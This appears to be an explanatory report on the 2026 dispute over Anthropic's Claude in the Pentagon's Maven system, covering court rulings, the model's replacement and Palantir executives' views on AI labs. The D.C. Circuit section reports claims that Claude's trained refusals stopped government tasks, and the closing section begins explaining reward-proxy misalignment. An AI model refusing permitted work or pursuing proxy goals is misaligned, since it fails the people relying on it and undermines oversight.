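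In the second, harder case, a Palantir engineer asks Claude to find a bug in the code that draws Maven's map. Claude runs on a commercial server, and only the corrected code goes into Maven. The Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation did not forbid this if the engineer used Claude as a tool under a general licence. That fits the regulation's exemption for incidental equipment. But the department's lawyers added that the Pentagon could decide against such use under some other authority.

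Those assurances were also about section 3252, but the designation still in force rests on the 2018 law. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, said in April that the remaining restriction blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. That could well include using them to write code for a contract. Officials were also to write the removal order into contracts, so what Palantir is forbidden to do probably depends on the wording of its own contracts. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" over products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

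The main obstacle to Palantir offering Claude to civilian agencies was Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. Some agencies also applied the order to their contractors. An internal State Department message, for example, included the instruction to "strip them out as a sub". The California court stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's order, and neither of the Pentagon's designations covers civilian agencies' purchases. Palantir may therefore offer them Claude, although they can still choose another model.

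Only Hegseth's post would have prevented Palantir from using Claude in its work for the private manufacturer, and the government no longer defends that part of the post.

### The California case

On 26 March, Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make when it thinks the claimant is likely to win. She rejected "the Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026).

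The injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's and Hegseth's posts. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the Pentagon from lawfully moving to other suppliers, so it gave Palantir no right to keep Claude in Maven. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

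On 27 August, Lin made her final ruling on Anthropic's claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show three things:

1. The First Amendment protected what it had said. The government argued that statements about contract negotiations had no such protection. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been speaking about how the government should use AI, which is a matter of public concern.
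2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government did not dispute this.
3. The speech was a substantial reason for the response. Here Lin relied mostly on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum gave the company's hostility in the press as a reason why the risk had grown.

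The Pentagon's past dealings with Anthropic also supported the company. The Pentagon had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply chain concern before 2 March 2026.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. This objection is reasonable, since Anthropic announced its refusal and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same statement, which makes their effects hard to separate. But by that stage the government had to prove the point, and its own filings undermined it. It had told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, and by that reasoning Anthropic would have been a risk even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

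Lin found other faults with the section 3252 designation. In her view, Congress wrote that law to deal with covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any. Pentagon regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, did so instead. Lin also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment right to due process by acting without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond.

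Lin decided that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation and Hegseth's ban set aside. But she rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and ruled in favour of several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so Palantir still could not offer the military Claude against the Pentagon's wishes.

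### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. On 8 April, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused in its *Order* (2026) to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

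Lin's August ruling did not change this. The government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported.

On 25 September the panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in case No. 26-1049, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued integration into its information systems was a national security risk of the kind the law covers, whether the Pentagon "or its contractors" did the integrating. This conclusion covers what Palantir had done with Claude in Maven but not Palantir's work for other customers, because it concerns the Pentagon's own systems.

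The majority's reasoning depends on a supplier's power to shape its model before delivery. Claude keeps its trained refusals on a closed network, so Anthropic can affect what happens there without access to it. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the majority wrote that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

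If Claude refused a task during a military operation, the operation might fail. Katsas called this "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology, and found that he had acted within his powers under both the 2018 law and the Constitution (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

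This is a better argument than Michael's original one about interference during a mission, which the government dropped in California. But the majority's reasoning would probably also let the Pentagon designate most of Anthropic's competitors if it came to distrust them. Other labs also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The evidence of harm is also fairly weak, since the refusals the government kept citing in California were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not in military use.

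The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about procedure. The 2018 law generally requires the Pentagon to notify a supplier and disclose its reasons before excluding it. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it did not receive the 3 March determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Deutscher attributed the conflict between the two courts to the different laws they applied. That explains part of it, since a law about what "any person" might "manipulate" covers more than a law about an adversary's sabotage. But it does not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, because both applied the same First Amendment and the Pentagon based both designations largely on Michael's memorandum. Lin took Michael's complaints about the press as evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. The majority in Washington thought Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses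 gave the Pentagon a reasonable ground for excluding it, whatever officials had said about the company's opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which she apparently thought Anthropic did not meet. If she was right, Hegseth had no power to use the law against the company, and the court did not need to consider how far to defer to him on national security.

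The decision worried other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticised the majority in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the range of conduct that can make a supplier a risk and for leaving contractors more uncertain. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The ruling does not require this, but it would be the safest course for a small contractor that could not easily separate its Pentagon work from the rest of its business. Palantir has a large commercial business and would have much more to lose by stopping.

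### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, with the full court sitting instead of a panel of three. Frazier (2026) supported the request in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. He objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words gave a different picture of the threats the law was meant to address.

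Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to hear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence, and appeals courts seldom grant requests for a full-court hearing, but the split between Washington and California may make this one more likely to succeed.

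No decision on the request was public by early December, so the exclusion under the 2018 law still applied to Palantir's work for the Pentagon. If the full court overturned the exclusion, Palantir could lawfully offer Claude to the military again, but the Pentagon could still refuse it or forbid its use in Palantir's contracts.

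## Replacing Claude in the Maven Smart System, March to October 2026

The Pentagon went ahead with removing Claude despite the lawsuits. The removal order of 5 March gave Palantir 180 days to take it out of Maven, and by the autumn both the Pentagon and Palantir said that Claude had been removed. It is less clear exactly when this happened and whether the military lost anything by it, because much of the public evidence comes from people who wanted the change to look easy.

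### What has to change along with the model

Changing the model itself is quick. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, published in early March. Palantir's software sends text to a model and gets text back, so in principle an engineer can send the same text to a different model. It takes longer to rework everything that people have built around the old model and adjusted to suit it.

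Maven offers several ways to build such things. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes three of them from Palantir's unpublished documentation. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio gives them assistants that can use their organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets them build, test and release functions that call a language model, without writing code. Military users therefore probably built some of what depended on Claude, and Palantir could not fix all of it centrally.

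Suppose a naval intelligence officer has used Maven Logic to build a workflow, or series of automated tasks. At five every morning, it collects the night's reports on a stretch of coast and prompts Claude to write a one-page summary with a reference for every claim. It then puts the ships named in the summary on Maven's map. The officer reads the page, corrects it and sends it to her commander.

She may have spent months adjusting the prompt, the written instructions that the workflow sends to Claude. If Claude wrote too much, for instance, she might have told it to be brief. A model that already writes tersely may take that instruction too far and shorten "possibly a fast attack craft" to "a fast attack craft". Her commander then receives a guess as a fact, on a page that looks the same as usual. When the Pentagon tested rival models, they did respond differently to the same prompts, and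 varying the prompts between models helped to get the best out of them, according to a senior defence official in The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report from May.

The workflow also relies on the model to request data correctly. To put a ship on the map, the model has to request its latest position from one of Palantir's tools, in the exact format the tool requires. If the new model gets the format wrong, the request fails and the officer sees an error. It would be worse if the model skipped the request and copied a position from a six-hour-old report. The ship would then appear in the wrong place, and nothing on the screen would warn her.

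To catch such mistakes, a team could run old reports through the new model and compare the results with summaries that analysts had approved. Rare errors are hard to find this way. If the new model makes a serious mistake in one summary out of 100, a test on 30 summaries has about a 74% chance of finding none. For each workflow, the team would need about 300 summaries to bring that chance down to 5%, and somebody would have to check each one against the original reports.

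The new model needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes in the department can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". If the Pentagon tests each version of the replacements separately, as it did with Claude, every update will need another review, and the officer will have to check her summaries again.

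The officer also has to unlearn habits she formed with Claude. If she knows that Claude mixes up ships with similar names, she checks the names and skims the rest, but the new model may make its mistakes in the parts she skims. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to hand too much over to machines, known as automation bias, worried that the risk would be slightly higher early in the change. The heaviest users are probably the most at risk, because they built the most customised workflows and learned Claude's weaknesses best.

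Kahn's description of how the military used Claude suggests the damage would be somewhat limited. She said Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. A person would normally read the faulty summary before anyone acted on it, but that person would have learned what to check from using the old model.

### March to May: estimates and tests

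A week after the removal order, Palantir was still running Claude. On 12 March, at a Palantir conference in Maryland, its chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC that the Pentagon was planning to phase out Anthropic but "currently, it's not phased out" (TradingPedia, 2026). He added that Palantir's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably be integrated with other large language models", according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

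The Pentagon was itself still using Claude in the war against Iran, so Karp was not defying it. He also sounded fairly relaxed about losing one supplier. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," he told Mathews (2026) the same day, in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*, meaning that the military used language models (LLMs) through Palantir's layers of software. On that view, Palantir would keep its place whichever model it ran.

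Others expected more trouble. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official who predicted, before the break, that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters in early March that it used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model. Reuters could not determine how long that would take, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

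Ordinary code runs the same whether a person or Claude wrote it, so the use of Claude Code does not by itself show that Maven would stop working without Claude. Prompts tuned to Claude, however, can produce different results with another model. The amount of work needed to replace Claude therefore depended on how much of Maven was ordinary code and how much was prompts, and Palantir has not made those proportions public.

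The estimates that followed ranged from weeks to more than a year:

- On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said he would need over a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that he was pursuing several models as alternatives.
- A contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months, in a story published by Air Force Times (2026) on 19 March.
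- Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, put certification at 12 to 18 months where a new system replaces an existing one.
- Emil Michael told a defence conference that he expected minimal disruption, because the Pentagon was already adopting other AI systems, MeriTalk reported.

These people were estimating different things. Saunders's figure was for certifying a whole new system, but only one component of Maven changed. That is probably the main reason his figure was much too high for Maven.

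A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the change from Claude because they were still using it to create workflows. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had made for sifting through large amounts of data. One official said staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, in programs such as Microsoft Excel. With Anthropic suing, others prepared to return to Claude in case the two sides settled. Contractors had to choose between committing to another lab and removing Claude in a way they could quickly reverse.

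The Marine Corps moved faster. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs its Project Dynamis, said on 20 March that the service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Users may therefore have stopped using Claude in Maven at different times.

The Pentagon had started testing replacements at the beginning of March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It recruited 25 "power users", people who already relied heavily on its AI tools, from five regional commands. They tried models from OpenAI and Google and, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), xAI's Grok. Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic, the senior official told Bloomberg, but they objected less than the Pentagon had feared. The official would not share any measurements or rankings.

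Heavy users were a good choice because they had the most to lose from a bad replacement, but 25 people is a small group. If they had no real preference between two models, a given model would still win by at least 15 votes to 10 about one time in five. The Pentagon also ran the tests on a separate platform, so the results could show which model people liked but not whether the naval officer's summary would still work in Maven.

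On 1 May, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, signed agreements that approved their technology for classified use, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Generals and military commands had also been calling much smaller firms. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, described a surge of interest in Smack Technologies, a defence start-up with 19 employees. Neither the agreements nor this interest immediately put a new model into Maven. When CSIS wrote about the agreements with the large labs, it was still unclear which of their models, if any, would become available in Maven. In late May, Bloomberg reported that the military still relied heavily on Claude for Maven.

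### Conflicting accounts of when Claude was gone

The Pentagon had pushed back its target before the 180 days ran out. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, roughly the original date, but the department-wide target was already the end of September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

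Michael then told the news site Breitbart that the Pentagon had removed more than 90% of Anthropic's software, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026) reported the same figure on 26 August. On 10 September, Michael briefed a small group of reporters on the progress, including Vincent, whose *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) covers the briefing.

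On 5 October, the BBC reported the Pentagon's announcement that it had finished replacing Claude, but the BBC's own sources contradicted this. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was in several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on the BBC's. Sankar appeared on *Face the Nation*, a Sunday interview programme, on 11 October (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), and *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported his answers.

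| Date | Speaker | Account | What the speaker could know | What the speaker had at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | Michael | Over 90% of Anthropic's software removed from the department | Progress reports from across the Pentagon | He had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case against it |
| 10 September | Michael | About 90% of classified work moved; Palantir's Maven work moved "months ago" | The same | The same, with the D.C. Circuit still to rule |
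| 5 October | The Pentagon, to the BBC | Use of Claude has ceased | Its own records, if every office reported accurately | It had missed its first deadline |
| 5 October | The BBC's sources | Claude in use the week before | Probably their own part of the department | Unknown |
| 11 October | Sankar | "It's already been replaced", with no operational impact | Palantir's software, and less about other systems | Palantir sells the ability to switch models, and the Pentagon is a major customer |

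Most of these accounts are consistent if Maven is considered separately from the rest of the Pentagon. Maven still ran on Claude in late May. If "months ago" means at least two months before 10 September, Palantir had finished replacing Claude by about early July, three to four months after the removal order. The remaining tenth of the classified work would then have been outside Palantir's part of Maven, which is plausible because defence staff also used Claude Gov on Amazon's infrastructure.

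The BBC's sources do not necessarily contradict the Pentagon either. The week before 5 October began on 28 September, two days before the revised deadline. Staff could have used Claude until the deadline, or a few days past it, and the Pentagon could still have truthfully said on 5 October that they had stopped. The accounts would conflict if the sources had seen Claude in Maven itself. Michael's "months ago" would then be wrong, or it would be true of the main system while some unit kept using an old workflow.

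Michael's figure of 90% deserves less trust than his statement about Maven. It hardly changed between late August and 10 September, which suggests either that the last systems were difficult or that he was giving a round number. It could also be a share of systems, users or queries. Moving Maven alone, with its tens of thousands of users, would affect a count of users far more than a count of systems.

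The Pentagon's statement that use had "ceased" may also have had an exception. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 16 August that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, was still allowed to use Anthropic's products despite the ban. Senior officials there argued that without Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, it would be far harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. If that permission lasted into October, Claude had left Maven and most military offices, but the department had not completely stopped using Anthropic's technology.

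Sankar's claim that the Pentagon had replaced Claude is credible for Maven, because his company did the work there and Michael had said the same thing a month earlier. For systems that Palantir does not run, Sankar was presumably relying on what the Pentagon told him.

His claim that there was no operational impact is weaker. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) pointed out that he was speaking as a military contractor. Palantir can probably tell whether Maven kept running and whether people kept using it, but it is less able to tell whether a commander received a poorer summary. The staff who went back to Excel in March were also worse off, even if no operation failed as a result.

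The timing also made the change easier. The 38 days of strikes on Iran that Stanley described in September probably fell in March and early April, when Maven still ran on Claude. The new models may therefore not have been used under the same pressure.

Comparing planning times before and after the switch from Claude would give better evidence than an executive's assurance. Sankar said on CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. He was talking about AI in general, and language models supply only part of that gain. An official quoted by CSIS credited them with a fivefold increase in the speed of targeting, on top of a tenfold increase from software that recognises objects in images. With effects that large, a noticeably worse language model ought to slow planning down.

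### The quality of the replacements

Sankar said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so the military can run a copy on its own machines without the developer's continuing help. That removes one of the Pentagon's worries about Anthropic, namely that a supplier might withdraw. Sankar said the people who build an application choose which model it uses.

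Michael told reporters on 10 September that the move away from Anthropic had "been great". He said people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He added that each model had different strengths depending on the mission.

This is second-hand praise from the official who had most to gain from it, and he gave no figures. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. Michael was describing newer versions of ChatGPT, whereas the Claude models in Maven probably dated from before the break, since the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic as a supplier in March. The field changes every few months, so users might well prefer a newer model from any leading lab. In May, Michael said he expected rivals to match Anthropic's best models every month or two.

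In March, however, an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. This does not contradict what Michael said about Grok's speed, because a model can be both fast and inconsistent. Speed would help an analyst who sorts thousands of short messages, but the naval officer who produces one summary each morning would probably rather wait a minute longer for a reliable one.

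In September, a US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official was talking about the GenAI.mil website, not Maven, and attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's limits: it could not be connected to other software, did not allow users to build agents and had no access to their email. A better model would not have removed those limits, so the complaint is mostly evidence of how much depends on the software around a model. It is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT or Claude works better in Maven.

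Michael also argued that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He said the Pentagon might have chosen a model that later fell behind its competitors, leaving its forces stuck with it. In his view, the department needs several models because the lead in AI changes every month. He had explained earlier that it could not "just turn on a few other models" when the dispute began, because connecting to classified systems takes so much work.

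This is a good argument, and the events of 2026 support it. If the Pentagon had already had a second approved model in Maven, it would have needed less time to remove the first. But keeping several models takes more work. To be able to switch between three, the naval officer would need a tested prompt for each, and somebody would have to repeat the tests whenever a model changed.

The argument also doesn't justify excluding Claude. A department that wants protection against any one lab falling behind would normally keep Claude and add the others. Michael needed his separate case about supply-chain risk to support removing it.

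Palantir benefits whichever AI model the Pentagon uses. Sankar told CBS that the ability to choose and switch models was driving the company's commercial growth, and the replacement of Claude gave him a prominent example to show customers. The replacement also made the Pentagon less dependent on any one AI lab, but it still relies on Palantir just as much, because Palantir's software connects the models to the military's data.

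## What Palantir's leaders said about Anthropic and other AI labs, to October 2026

While Palantir's engineers were replacing Claude in Maven, its leaders publicly attacked AI labs, though the company kept buying from them. Alex Karp, the chief executive, complained mostly about how the labs charge and what happens to their customers' data, and Shyam Sankar mostly about what people at the labs believe.

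### Karp's complaints about tokens and data

Karp made his best-known attack on the labs on 1 July 2026, when the television channel CNBC asked him about a deal between Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia. The two companies had announced that they would work together on open models for US agencies, according to PC Gamer's *Something has gone completely wrong*. Karp said American businesses were "livid" because they were "paying for tokens that create no value" and also giving away their intellectual property (CNBC's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026)).

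Karp had already mocked "tokenmaxxing" in June, when companies were running as many tokens of text as possible through AI models and often treating the volume as a measure of progress. He compared the habit to a porn addiction, Billionaires.Africa (2026) reported. By that measure, an employee who has a model rewrite one memo twenty times would count as a better user than a colleague who gets a good answer at the first attempt, and the company would pay for all twenty versions.

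Karp also asked why the labs charge for tokens if their models are so valuable. Someone who could make a client $1 billion, he said, would ask for 30% of it. This argument is weaker. A hospital would pay far more than the going rate to keep its lights on, but electricity companies charge by the kilowatt-hour because they can measure electricity much more easily than its value to the hospital. Labs can likewise measure tokens more easily than their value to a customer. Competition between labs also keeps the price down, so a low price doesn't show that the customer gets little out of the model. Palantir itself had advertised how much time an American insurer saved with Claude. Karp would presumably reply that Palantir's software made those tokens useful. That may be true, but then the problem is how companies use tokens, and charging differently would not fix it.

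On data, he complained that the labs take their customers' "alpha", a finance term for whatever lets a firm beat its competitors. For example, a maker of aircraft parts might send a model its suppliers' prices, its defect reports and the rules its best planner uses to schedule work. If the lab kept this data and trained its next model on it, a rival might be able to get the planner's method by asking that model. The lab could also sell its own planning product.

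Whether this happens depends on whether the lab stores the texts and whether its contract lets it train on them. Karp based the accusation on what clients had told him and said many of them did not want to speak in public, so outsiders can't check it. But the questions he wanted customers to ask are sensible for any buyer: who owns the data, where the lab keeps it, and whether the prompts are secure. He accepted that even a lab's closed model would be fine if customers got good answers to these questions.

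Karp overstated how far Palantir's software solves the problem. He called it safe partly because the model "doesn't touch your underlying data". The software limits which records a model receives, and it can keep the lab out of the exchange, as it did on the Pentagon's classified networks. But the model still has to receive the relevant records to answer a question. The customer's protection comes from controlling where the model runs and who can read what passes through it.

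Karp applied the same reasoning to the military. He asked whether the country would "outsource the battlefield of this country to the consensus view in Silicon Valley", and whether the Pentagon or the lab would control a model's weights (its trained parameters). His questions resemble Hegseth's objection to Anthropic's two exceptions. If the Pentagon holds the weights, it can train the model further to refuse less, which it cannot do with a closed model unless the lab agrees.

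He was friendlier about the people involved. "There's nothing more fun than debating Dario in private," he said of Amodei, and denied that he was insulting anyone. He also admitted profiting from the customers' unhappiness. Palantir's shares rose 8% that day, according to the Star-Telegram, or about 9%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* (2026).

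### Where Palantir and the labs compete

The labs supply Palantir, but they also sell to the same companies and agencies it does. Sankar told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that a manufacturer typically uses separate systems for its product designs, assembly line, inventory and sales orders (Douthat (2025), *What Palantir Sees*). A manufacturer that wants AI to warn it when a late delivery will hold up production could buy Palantir's software, which joins these systems and can call on Claude or another model. Or it could buy Claude directly from Anthropic and have its own engineers connect the systems. Anthropic can earn money from Claude either way, but Palantir earns nothing if the manufacturer does the work itself.

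Sankar told Douthat that Palantir's greatest competition in the commercial world was customers' wish to build their own systems. Tools such as Claude Code probably strengthen this competition, because a small team can now write software it would once have had to buy. Anthropic is therefore helping Palantir's customers do without Palantir, even if it never tries to copy Palantir's products.

The labs are also building more software around their models. Sankar gave ChatGPT and the labs' coding assistants as examples, and took them as evidence that a model needs software to be useful. That seems right, but it also gives the labs a reason to move into Palantir's part of the business. Palantir and the labs already overlap in government, where Anthropic has its own application for federal workers and had its own agreement with the Pentagon.

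Palantir has a financial reason to want models to be interchangeable. Suppose the manufacturer would pay up to $10 million a year for a working system, and running the model costs $1 million. If only Claude is good enough, Anthropic can demand a large share of the other $9 million, because the system is worthless without Claude. If three labs' models would do equally well, none of them can charge much more than $1 million without losing the work to another. Palantir and the manufacturer then split the rest.

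Palantir gains when models get better, and Sankar told Douthat that he wanted them to. But it gains most when several labs improve together, whereas Anthropic gains most when Claude is well ahead. Open-weight models suit Palantir even better, because customers can run them without paying a lab for each token. They also suit Palantir's partner Nvidia, because customers still need chips. Karp said on CNBC that the two parts of the AI business that make money are computing power, which Nvidia sells, and Palantir's own layer of software.

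He also claimed that Palantir could make an application built on an open model perform as well as one built on a leading lab's model. This is plausible for routine work, such as sorting delivery notices, where the best model may be no better than a decent one, but less so for difficult work. Karp called his argument "slightly self-centered".

Karp's criticism of the labs is broadly consistent with Palantir's use of Claude. In March he had said that Palantir was still using it, and in June he boasted that most of what Anthropic talks about in public was running on Palantir (CNBC's *Alex Karp* (2026)). He was telling customers that buying directly from a lab is risky and that using the same lab's model through Palantir is safer. This is his sales pitch, though he may also sincerely believe it.

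### Sankar on AI as a substitute religion

Sankar's argument about beliefs predates the dispute with the Pentagon. In October 2025 he told Douthat that secular people in Silicon Valley were "filling the God-shaped hole in their heart" with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think at least as well as a person. He accepted that models were improving, but saw no evidence for a sudden leap after which they would "turn us into house cats". He also called the talk of doom "a fund-raising shtick", saying that a lab that predicts mass unemployment can tell investors to buy in or be poor.

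He contrasted the talk of doom with his own experience with Palantir's customers. He described a nurse in Tampa who spends less time on clinical notes and more at the bedside, and a maker of submarine parts who spends less time replanning work. He said such workers were "wildly positive" about their children's future with AI.

Sankar returned to the subject in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote in a post that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 70 million views by the next day, according to PBS News Hour. On 14 September Sankar replied in the online newspaper The Free Press with *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). He called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its followers to Lenin's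 vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply.

*'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the same warnings as a "hoax" at about the same time. Sankar had told Douthat his view about eleven months earlier, so he was probably not just following the government, but his view matched that of the government, Palantir's most important customer.

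On *Face the Nation* on 11 October, Sankar said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude. He also called effective altruism a "millenarian doomsday cult" and said that "the vast majority" of AI researchers in the United States shared its worldview. He said many of them had taken up smoking to show one another how sure they were that AI would cure cancer. The interviewer, Margaret Brennan, interrupted to say that this made no sense.

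Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir’s CTO claims AI researchers are smoking*, pointed out that Sankar cited no evidence for either claim. The smoking claim has a little support. Business Insider reported in September that some start-up founders had taken up smoking, partly for networking. One of them, whose company makes a wearable AI device, said that AI robots were supposed to have cured lung cancer by the time he got it. But the report described a few founders, not "so many" researchers. Sankar didn't name any of the smokers, so no specific person could confirm or deny his claim. Gruber (2026), in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, assumed that they must work at Anthropic, but this was a guess.

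The claim about "the vast majority" matters more because Sankar's argument that one movement drives the warnings depends partly on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that many effective altruists have gone to work on safety at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not every safety researcher belongs to the movement.

Belief in AGI also extends well beyond effective altruists. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) also alleges cult-like belief, but her target is the idea of AGI itself. Her first example is SpaceX, whose pitch to investors relies heavily on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI. If belief in AGI makes a lab an unreliable partner, the same objection applies to SpaceX's xAI, one of the labs that replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon.

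### Does the argument show that the warnings are wrong?

Sankar told Douthat that religious people are the most sceptical about AGI. A critic could answer that they doubt it because it threatens their faith. Neither point tells us much about AI, because where a belief comes from does not decide whether it is true.

Sankar's argument has some force on this point, because where a belief comes from affects how much the number of believers should count. Agreement among a thousand researchers would mean a lot if they had become worried by studying the evidence independently, but much less if most of them had picked up the worry from the same friends and the same few books. That is a reason to examine the researchers' arguments without being impressed by how many people accept them.

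Some of the evidence fits the charge about fund-raising poorly. Coxon said that he quit before his shares in Anthropic vested, and wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), an article hostile to the movement. Such a request seems unlikely to attract investors, but executives could still find the fear useful. Karp suggested a different motive on CNBC in September, when he said that the labs wanted the government to cap their liability for what their models do (Novak, *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, 2026). That motive might explain what a company's lawyers want, but it doesn't explain why someone would resign.

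Safety researchers also have technical reasons for worry, which make no appeal to faith. Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said there was a serious risk that current systems are not aligned enough to go safely through recursive self-improvement. A model is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intended. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the work of building better AI, which then builds better AI again. The argument goes roughly like this:

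1. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well on some test or rating. The score is only a stand-in for what they want.
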